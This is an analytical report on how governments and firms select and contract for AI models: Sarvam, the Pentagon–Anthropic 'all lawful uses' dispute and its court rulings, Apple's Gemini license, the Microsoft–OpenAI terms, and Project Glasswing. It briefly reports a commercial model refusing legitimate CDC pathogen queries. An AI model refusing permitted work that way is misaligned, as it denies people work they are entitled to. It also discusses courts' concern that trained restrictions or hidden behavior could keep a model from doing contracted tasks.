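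In May 2025 Sarvam released Sarvam-M, a model built by further training Mistral Small, an open model from the French company Mistral. Critics asked why the company that was supposed to give India its own model had started from a European one. Sarvam-M was separate from the model the government had backed, so it broke no promise, but it left people unsure whether Sarvam could train a large model from scratch. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (weights) and said it had trained both from scratch.

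The ministry learned far more about the teams from the Korean design. Within a year it had found that one of its five choices fell below a benchmark threshold and that another had reused existing weights. It also had comparable scores for four models from tests that the teams did not run. Motif's record is the best evidence against choosing on proposals alone. The ministry rejected the company after its presentation in 2025, and a year later Motif had the highest index score of any Korean entrant. Motif had public GPUs and outside data by then, so the rejection wasn't necessarily wrong at the time.

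This information was expensive for South Korea, where keeping one extra team for half a year now costs about 40 billion won ($30 million) in GPUs alone. The teams also spend part of each half-year preparing for the next review, and the ministry lost Naver during the process. India ran no parallel trials, so it could spread its chips over more projects, but it had to commit about 4,000 GPUs to Sarvam before seeing the model Sarvam would train with them. It could have learned some of what it was missing at low cost by giving its twenty best applicants a small, equal allowance of chips and comparing the models they trained before it made the large grants.

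## Negotiated government contracts: the Pentagon and the frontier AI companies

The US Defense Department, which began calling itself the Department of War in September 2025, had less need to hold a contest because it wanted models that American companies had already built, and its staff could try them before signing anything. In June 2025 it reached an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI, and in July agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI. It could not test in advance how each company would behave as a supplier, and within eight months it was trying to shut Anthropic out of defense work altogether.

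### How the department chose

The department used prototype "other transaction" agreements, which Congress exempted from most procurement law so that the military could work with companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. In an ordinary competitive purchase, the agency must follow its published criteria and defend its decision if a losing bidder protests. With a prototype agreement, it has to use competition only as far as practicable, and it can negotiate prices, ownership of the results and terms of use separately with each company. It can also move from a successful prototype to full production without a second competition if it chose the supplier competitively the first time, so a place among the four could be worth far more than $200 million.

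The department announced the awards without scores or a ranking, so outsiders can't tell how close any other company came to winning one. The visible hurdles concern security. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, also authorized Anthropic's model Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work. A newcomer would probably need about 18 months as well before it could take on classified projects.

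None of these checks concerned terms of use. Anthropic's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but officials still granted the clearance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a compulsory clause in the department's AI contracts in January 2026, about six months after the awards. The department thus set a decisive criterion after it had chosen the companies, as South Korea did with its definition of training from scratch.

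### What a government customer receives

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users available through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic hands the model to the department or its main contractor, so on the ladder of rights this is close to hosting the weights under contract. The department and the cloud companies test each model before they approve it. Once a model is running, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. It also can't update the model directly, because each new version is a separate model that has to pass the tests again.

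Commercial customers get Claude with three layers of protection: training that shapes how the model behaves, software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. The government version keeps some of the training. Its monitoring software can only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Its usage policy is also looser, and by January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

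Agencies want a separate version because the ordinary commercial model can refuse legitimate requests. In 2025, it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A public health agency routinely asks about dangerous pathogens, but the commercial model also serves strangers, from whom the same questions would be alarming. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

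The two remaining restrictions on military use were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. There was therefore moral hazard on the buyer's side too, since Anthropic might have learned of a breach only through a leak. The restrictions depended on officers and government lawyers choosing to honor them, so it is a little surprising that both sides fought so hard over them.

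### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025, the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December 2025 to early March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

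The department argues first that Congress and the courts set limits on the military and voters can remove the people who command it, while a supplier that adds its own limits makes defense policy without any of that accountability. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls this "reverse regulation". It accepts that use restrictions are common and generally legal, but objects to companies using their leverage to settle fundamental questions of privacy and national security.

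"Mass surveillance" has no agreed boundary, so an intelligence officer who searches a large collection of messages for one suspect can't be sure whether the search counts. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that a company is free to criticize the government and refuse its business. He objects to the uncertainty that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates when it accepts the business but reserves control over lawful uses.

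Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how these models fail, and that the company was not questioning the department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic believed Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake.

On surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law had not caught up with AI. Legislators wrote the existing rules when large-scale monitoring required many analysts, and a model that can read millions of records removes that obstacle without breaking any rule. The department would also largely judge for itself, often in secret, whether its uses were "lawful". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so Anthropic was not trying to force its product on anyone.

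Anthropic's reliability argument is stronger than its surveillance argument for now, but better models would weaken it, and the department can run its own tests. Better models would not weaken the surveillance argument, but it is a claim about what the law should be, on which an AI company has no special authority. The department had a good argument for refusing Anthropic's terms and buying elsewhere, but it needed a further argument to justify punishing the company for offering them.

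The negotiations also had to deal with exceptions to the bans. Michael later said that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed one. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any such role beyond the usage policy, and it treated the remark as an offer of flexibility. Both readings are reasonable, because the offer gave the department a way to get exceptions but could also make a mission depend on whether the company answered the call.

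At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that none of the department's many other vendors had raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would cut it off from the department's partners and designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that the company is essential to it.

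On February 27, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the department. Hegseth's January instruction required any such contract to include the "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI and the department had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater", though he was a rival who had just lost the business. In principle, a technical safeguard has an advantage over a contractual ban because it can work without the supplier watching the customer. But it blocks only what it can detect, and an analyst could break a surveillance project into hundreds of small tasks, such as matching two lists of names, that look harmless individually.

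### The designation

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as answering customers' emails.

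The formal designation followed on March 3, under two separate statutes. It was based on a four-page memo by Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He also argued that its insistence on restrictions and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had made it an unacceptable risk. On March 4, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

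Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies outside the military also began cutting off Claude. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they lasted, would cost it 50 to 100% of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

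### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had acted under two laws. Both allow the department to exclude a supplier from certain purchases, but they define the risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, extraction of data, other manipulation |
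| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Against the department, August 27, 2026 | For the department, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in August. She read section 3252 as reflecting Congress's concern about covert acts, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a military system, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a negotiation. Hegseth also did not tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, although the statute requires this. Under the department's own rules, its under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but the official negotiating with Anthropic provided it instead.

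By August the department had largely stopped arguing the risk at the center of Michael's memo. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model running on military systems, and the government did not dispute that evidence. Government lawyers argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future version before delivery. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could do that, and that the department tests each model before using it. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand, when a short reply could have cleared up the misunderstanding about access.

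Lin's most serious finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. The government said it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. She rejected this because the restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, while the February announcements and Michael's memo attacked the company's rhetoric and publicity. The government's best evidence is probably Hegseth's ultimatum, in which he offered to drop the threat in return for a contract term and did not ask for silence. But a dispute over a contract term doesn't explain a ban that covered agencies with no military role, or a boycott of Anthropic by every defense contractor. The government conceded that no statute authorized the boycott.

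The D.C. Circuit had seemed more sympathetic to the department from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology during a war, which the United States was then fighting against Iran. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI models "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

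The September decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word had to imply bad intent because the statute lists it alongside sabotage and malicious acts. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, disagreed and treated motive as irrelevant. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority counted training as manipulation when it embeds restrictions that stop Claude from doing certain tasks. In passages quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges said they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but found it reasonable for the department to fear that the company might stop Claude from doing work the contract allowed. They also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

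Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its limits does not pose the kind of danger for which the statute permits blacklisting, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Testing can miss hidden behavior, so the majority's worry has some basis, but it applies to every frontier model. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others. All the major developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading all of them manipulate their products. The department must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary, so the broad definition doesn't automatically disqualify every developer, but it leaves the choice of whom to exclude mostly to the department. Anthropic's openness arguably made Claude easier to check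 than competing models, because testers knew which two kinds of refusal to look for.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, which are worded differently. They are harder to reconcile on retaliation, because the same officials took both actions in the same week over the same dispute. For now, contractors have to follow both rulings. The department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work, while Lin's injunction protects Anthropic's business with the rest of the government and contractors' dealings with the company that are unrelated to defense work. Neither court required the department to buy from Anthropic.

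On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On November 18, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The government's appeal against Lin's March order in the California case was still open in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

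### Hold-up from both directions

Each side in effect accused the other of hold-up. Trump and Hegseth said Anthropic was trying to "strong-arm" the military, and Anthropic said the government was using its power over a whole market to win a dispute over one contract.

On a narrow definition, it was the department that demanded new terms. Anthropic's restrictions dated from the start of the relationship, and it loosened them during the talks. But GenAI.mil was a new deployment, so either side was entitled to ask for different terms there and walk away if the other refused. The problem arose when the department attached consequences for business unrelated to GenAI.mil.

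Anthropic's agreement could pay at most $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year. The company estimated the damage from the ban at "multiple billions" of dollars in 2026 alone, at least twenty times that yearly average. On these figures, giving in would have been the better financial choice. Anthropic's refusal suggests that it placed a very high value on the two restrictions or on its reputation for keeping them, or that it expected the courts to step in.

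Other suppliers now have to take the same threat into account. If a similar ban would cost a company $5 billion in other sales over a year, and the company puts the chance of such a ban at 2% a year, its expected loss is $100 million a year, as much as an agreement like Anthropic's could pay. The company could ask for a higher price, stay out, or accept every term the department proposes. Accepting the terms would reduce the risk at a lower cost.

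The department might welcome that last response, but a supplier that fears a ban also has a reason to keep quiet about what its model does badly, which the department needs to know before it gives the model a dangerous job. The threat also discourages developers with firm limits from applying, so it selects for companies willing to sell without conditions. Some of those companies will trust the military's judgment, but others may not have looked closely at how their models fail, and the department cannot easily tell which are which.

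Anthropic also had power over the department, but it took effect more slowly. Anthropic could not suddenly cut off service by switching off a running model, but the department depended on it for the next version, and models become outdated quickly. The department had also built Claude into so many of its systems that it gave itself 180 days to remove it. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it failed to help during the phase-out, which suggests that the government knew it couldn't stop using Claude overnight.

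Having several suppliers is the usual protection against this kind of dependence, and the department's decision to use four seems to have worked. Hegseth could tell Anthropic that he had alternatives, and OpenAI had announced a deal by the day the talks collapsed. The alternatives also weaken the case for the designation, because a buyer that can switch suppliers can protect itself by ending the contract. The department's best reply is that a defense subcontractor may build Claude into its own product, where the model would remain even after the department ended its direct agreement with Anthropic. Lin noted that Michael's memo did not mention this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already seem to deal with risky subcontractors.

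Better contracts could have avoided some of this. The two sides could have listed the permitted exceptions in advance, or let the military act in an emergency and report afterwards, which would have removed the need for the phone call that worried Michael. They could also have agreed how long the department might keep using its last approved version if the contract ended, and who would pay for the replacement. A contract offers much less protection against a power the department holds by statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that, after the September ruling, the department may be able to use section 4713 against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans.

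## Negotiated licenses between companies: Apple with Google, Microsoft with OpenAI

Private companies also have to settle who may run a model, where its weights are stored and what happens if the parties disagree. In January 2026 Apple licensed Google's Gemini models as the base for its own. Microsoft has held a license to OpenAI's models since 2020, and the two companies rewrote their terms in October 2025 and again in April 2026. Neither Apple nor Microsoft held a public contest and neither contract is public, so most of what outsiders know comes from short announcements and leaks.

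### How Apple chose Gemini

In 2024 Apple promised a version of its assistant, Siri, that could understand what was on a user's screen and act inside apps, but failed to deliver it on time. On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement published by Google (2026). They said Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology", and that Apple had judged Google's technology the most capable foundation after "careful evaluation". They gave no test results, price or end date, and Daring Fireball (2026) noted that Apple declined to comment on the terms.

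The other details of the choice come from press reports that neither Apple nor Google has confirmed. According to Duffy (2026), in *Apple teams up with Google Gemini for AI-powered Siri*, Bloomberg had reported that Apple also considered OpenAI and Anthropic and planned to pay Google around $1 billion a year. Mint's *Apple signs multi-year deal with Google to finally fix Siri with Gemini* adds that the reported price was for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters.

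If the reports are right, Apple had three candidates and could make them compete for the deal without running an auction. It could also test their models in private before signing. Apple already did business with two of them. Siri had been passing some questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT since late 2024, and Google has long been the default search engine on Apple's devices, as Verdict's *Apple selects Google's Gemini models for Siri upgrade* notes. Years of dealings can show whether a supplier honors a contract when it becomes inconvenient, but this puts newer companies at a disadvantage because they have less of a record, however good their models are.

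The search arrangement also makes the price Apple pays for Gemini hard to interpret. According to evidence in a US court case, Google paid Apple about $20 billion for search in 2022, twenty times the reported yearly price of Gemini. Either company could have accepted a worse price in one deal in exchange for a better one in the other. Nothing shows that they did, but a ministry with two such deals would have to justify them carefully.

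### What Apple may do with Gemini

The January statement left unclear what "based on" meant. In March, 24.KG's *Google разрешила корпорации Apple создавать собственные ИИ-модели на базе Gemini* relayed a report by the website 9to5Mac that Apple had full access to Gemini in its own data centers and could distill it, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. If the report is accurate, Apple hosts a copy of Gemini under contract, which is the fourth rung of the ladder of rights. The ladder doesn't cover the distilled models, which are new weights on Apple's phones and servers that Google would find very hard to recall.

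In June, Apple confirmed the distillation but not the hosted copy. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Apple's vice president for AI, Amar Subramanya, said the company had refined four of its five new models "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software, said that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers. In its technical account, Apple describes all five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and says they shared a common starting point before it specialized them. Apple doesn't say whether that starting point included any of Google's weights, which South Korea's ministry would have required it to disclose, but it never promised its customers a model built from scratch.

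Two of the five models run on Apple's devices and two on its servers. The fifth and most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud and handles complex reasoning and tasks that need tools. This division limits Google's power over Apple, which would still have four models if Google withdrew its cloud. In Apple's own tests, human graders' overall satisfaction was only about 10% higher for Cloud Pro than for the next model down on text, and about 14% higher on images. These averages may hide a bigger gap on the hardest tasks.

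Apple depends on Google more for the next generation of models, because it would need Google's permission to distill a future version of Gemini. A multi-year term delays that renegotiation but ties Apple to a developer that may no longer be the best in two years. Google risks Apple learning enough during the contract to manage without it. The companies haven't said whether Apple may keep using the distilled models after the contract ends.

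### What Google can see

Apple wanted to use Google's machines without letting Google record requests, as a host normally can. It relies mainly on technology to prevent this. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes chips that use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the data center's owner can't read it. Each server must also prove cryptographically which software it is running, and Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved.

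A dishonest host might still tamper with the hardware. Apple therefore keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google machines involved. For components that could leak user data, the proof has to rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so compromising one isn't enough. Apple also promised to publish the software and let outside researchers test live servers.

These protections are stronger than a contract clause forbidding Google to look at users' requests, because Google would have to defeat the hardware as well as break the contract. Google can presumably see how busy the machines are, but it should not be able to see what users ask. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full protections over the summer, so early users did not have all of them. InfoQ (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed how much capacity Apple had reserved or in which of Google's regions.

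The same design prevents Google from monitoring for misuse. Apple can't review old requests either, since it promises that its servers never store them. Apple has to rely on the models' training and on separate guardrail models. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for an assistant that reads people's messages. It would be harder to defend for a model that could help someone break into a hospital's network, because a developer would want to review an account's history.

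By October 2026, Apple was extending the new Siri to older Apple TV boxes in beta, according to MacRumors. Code in a test version of the Apple TV software also pointed to a setting that would let Apple collect users' conversations with Siri to improve its models. If Google helps train the next generation of these models, users will want to know whether Google can see those conversations.

### Microsoft's exclusive license and its strange exit clause

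Microsoft started with much stronger rights. In 2019 it invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its only cloud provider. In September 2020 it obtained an exclusive license to GPT-3. Other customers could still send requests to OpenAI's servers, but only Microsoft had access to the underlying model and could build it into its own products.

Exclusivity protected Microsoft's investment. Microsoft was about to spend heavily on data centers for one small laboratory, and a rival could otherwise have waited for the model to succeed and then licensed it too. OpenAI got money and computing power that it could hardly have found elsewhere, but it gave up the ability to seek better terms from other companies later.

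The partnership also came to include a very unusual exit term, under which Microsoft would lose its rights to new technology once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The companies defined AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. OpenAI therefore knew the most about whether it had reached AGI and also stood to gain from saying so, and Microsoft could not easily check whether it was being honest.

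In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. This took the decision away from an interested party but did not make the definition more precise, and two honest experts could easily disagree by several years about when a system had met it. Rallies' *Microsoft Secures 20% of OpenAI Revenue Through 2032* reports that the same revision let OpenAI buy computing power elsewhere without offering Microsoft first refusal and gave Microsoft a stake of about 27%.

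### Exclusivity in return for certainty

The October terms lasted six months. In February 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced it would be the exclusive outside distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform for managing AI agents, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft objected but didn't go to court, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft reportedly worked out the new terms themselves (The Decoder, *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*). Microsoft (2026) announced them on April 27.

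| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until the panel confirms AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell access for other companies' software | Only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, until the panel confirms AGI | On any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue, reportedly 20%, until the panel confirms AGI | The same share through 2030, with a cap |
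| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Reportedly 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models | None |

*OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." The companies dropped the AGI clause, so no one has to decide what AGI is. The license now ends on a fixed date, which is crude but lets both sides know when it will end.

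Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue reportedly includes what OpenAI earns on rival clouds, which makes giving up exclusivity less costly for Microsoft. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI sells 100 through Azure alone, and Microsoft gets 20% of that plus a hosting profit of 15, for a total of 35. If OpenAI can sell on any cloud, it might sell 200, including 80 through Azure. Microsoft then gets 40 from its share and 12 from hosting, for a total of 52. If its share is capped at 30, it gets 42, and it is worse off than under exclusivity only if the cap is below 23. The real cap is secret, and it is unclear whether it applies annually. Microsoft calls it a "total cap", but a source told the Financial Times, in an article carried by The Irish Times, that it was probably annual.

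### A licensee that is also a rival

Under the new terms, each company depends less on the other, but still heavily. Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of its revenue, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Outsiders can't tell how much of this was the revenue share and how much was payment for cloud computing. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, relays an analysis of Microsoft's remaining exposure based on its filings. OpenAI can't leave quickly either, because it runs so much of its business on Microsoft's machines.

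Microsoft and OpenAI are both looking for alternatives to each other. OpenAI is signing up other cloud providers, and Microsoft has added Anthropic's Claude to parts of its Copilot assistant (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*). Microsoft is also training its own models. This creates a problem because a licensee learns a lot about how its supplier works and can use that knowledge to compete. The Apple deal has a milder form of the same problem.

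In October 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told employees that its new base model was stronger than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power to train. He said the comparison used technical information Microsoft held about OpenAI's models, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute*. Microsoft ran the tests itself, so the claim needs independent checking. But an ordinary customer couldn't have made the comparison, because it wouldn't know how much computing power OpenAI had used.

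OpenAI had seen the danger, and in April it said it was winding down the transfer of its frontier research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needs to sell the products. The limit is sensible but late, because Microsoft's engineers can't unlearn what OpenAI has already shown them. It is also hard to enforce, because OpenAI would have to show that an idea in Microsoft's model came from confidential papers and not from Microsoft's own researchers, who read the same public literature as everyone else.

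### Why companies can do this in private

Governments usually have to let any qualified supplier compete because officials spend other people's money, and published criteria make it harder for them to favor a friend. Apple's managers could also favor a friend, but its shareholders would bear the loss and its customers could buy a different phone. Apple can therefore act on evidence that an official would struggle to defend to a losing bidder, such as trust in a partner built over many years. Private talks also let the two sides show each other unreleased products.

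This argument covers the buyer's own mistakes but not harm to rivals and their customers, which is why competition authorities take an interest. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority spent more than a year examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control, so the deal didn't qualify for a merger investigation. Two months earlier, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission had warned that such partnerships can give cloud companies sensitive technical information that others can't get. Suleyman's comparison looks like an example of this.

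The Commission's staff could demand the contracts, but the public got only a report that left out much of the detail. Even less is known about Apple's license. In September 2025 the judge in the US case over Google's search monopoly barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, and he later limited its default deals to one year. A multi-year license for models inside Apple's own assistant may well fall outside both rules, because Apple isn't distributing the app. The companies haven't said whether the license restricts Apple's use of other developers' models, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether it shuts those developers out in practice.

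## Access by invitation: Anthropic's Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview by invitation to organizations that would use it to secure important software, an arrangement it called Project Glasswing. Anthropic thought the model was too dangerous to sell to most of the organizations that wanted it. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but it was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws in software that an attacker can use to break in) and at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them.

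### The first fifty

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but the announcement didn't name them.

The partners used the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they never held the weights. On the ladder of rights, their access was close to use with relaxed safeguards, because Anthropic had not yet built filters that could reliably block the model's most dangerous output and relied mainly on its choice of users instead.

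Partners were to use the model for defensive work. Anthropic expected them to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without looking at the source code, secure their devices and run penetration tests (simulated attacks). An attacker's requests would look much the same, so the restriction concerns whose systems a partner tests and how it uses the results.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or roughly $2 million each if spread evenly over about 50 organizations. The credits cost Anthropic less than their stated value because it valued them at its own list price. After using up the credits, organizations would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organizations.

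Giving away access to the model makes sense if the aim is to protect people who aren't part of the deal. A few volunteers may maintain free software that runs on a billion devices. They have no budget, and nearly all the benefit of a fix goes to other people, so an auction would rank them last.

### The June expansion and the unpublished criteria

The White House had objected to widening access, and Anthropic said it worked closely with the government for several weeks before announcing an expansion on June 2. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries. Many came from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications.

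Anthropic published a general criterion for selecting partners, which was that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

The announcement didn't specify those requirements. Anthropic didn't share the full list of new partners either. According to SecurityWeek, the Financial Times reported that the list included Samsung, NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the login software company Okta. Outsiders also can't tell which organizations asked for access and didn't get it.

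The 100-million-people criterion measures how much a partner has to protect, but it is little guide to whether the partner will guard its access carefully. A large water company could easily meet the criterion and still be careless with access. The security requirements addressed that risk, so they were probably the more important half of the screening. Anthropic might have worried that publishing them would help attackers, although most such rules, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, work just as well when attackers know about them. Anthropic published a set of this kind in October.

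### Why defenders should go first

Project Glasswing is an example of differential access, which means giving some users a capability earlier or more fully than others because of what they are likely to do with it. The case for it in cybersecurity starts from the fact that attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. If a program's maintainer finds and fixes a flaw first, an attacker who finds it later can't exploit it on any machine that has the fix.

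The other premise is that attackers will get similar models fairly soon. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have them within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. If that is right, withholding the model from everyone deprives defenders of months in which they could have used it, and releasing it to everyone gives attackers and defenders access at the same time, before any of the flaws are fixed.

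The value of a head start depends on the slowest step in fixing a flaw. Suppose a program has 600 serious flaws that a strong model can find, and its maintainers can find 150 a month but fix only 50. After a six-month head start, 300 flaws would still be open. Finding flaws twice as fast wouldn't change that, but fixing 100 a month would close all 600. Finding flaws without fixing them may make things worse, because a stolen list of open flaws would help attackers.

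The argument also affects who should be on the list. Each extra partner adds some protection and some risk of a leak. Makers of the most widely used software add the most protection because their updates benefit everyone who installs them, so a selector should start with them and extend access as the head start runs out. Anthropic has roughly followed this order. It also wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 partners can directly cover little of that need, since a fix to Windows, for example, doesn't repair software that a hospital's own staff wrote.

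Skeptics may still doubt that defenders will use the time well. CyberScoop cites a joint report by the security organizations Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and OWASP, which concluded that in the near term attackers using AI are likely to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

### Incumbents, outsiders and scarcity

Most of the named partners are among the world's largest technology companies, and several sell security products. A small security firm competing with CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks had reason to feel shut out. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run the cloud platforms where other participants can buy the model.

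Anthropic's justification is that its partners' systems make up a very large share of what attackers can target. This is convincing when a company such as Microsoft is fixing its own operating system, but less so when a partner builds the model into something it sells. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the next version of the model would soon be available in partners' security tools. More customers would then benefit from the model, but they would have to buy from a company that Anthropic had picked. Letting partners use early access only on their own code would have kept most of the public benefit and removed much of the favoritism.

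Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, complained that the membership criteria were opaque and that security teams outside the coalition had no published way to join. The second point was mostly true. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate Anthropic program, but an ordinary bank or hospital had to wait to hear from Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's rival program took applications. Anthropic thought it had only months, which is a decent reason for choosing the first 50 by invitation. This reason was weaker by June, because Anthropic could have published a form and a list of conditions while signing up the next 150.

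The charge of profiting from scarcity is harder to settle. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world's software, and Anthropic's mythology* compared the launch to that of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI called too dangerous to release in 2019 and then released in stages that same year. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was OpenAI's vice president of research at the time. The article also noted that partners would pay a premium price once the credits ran out.

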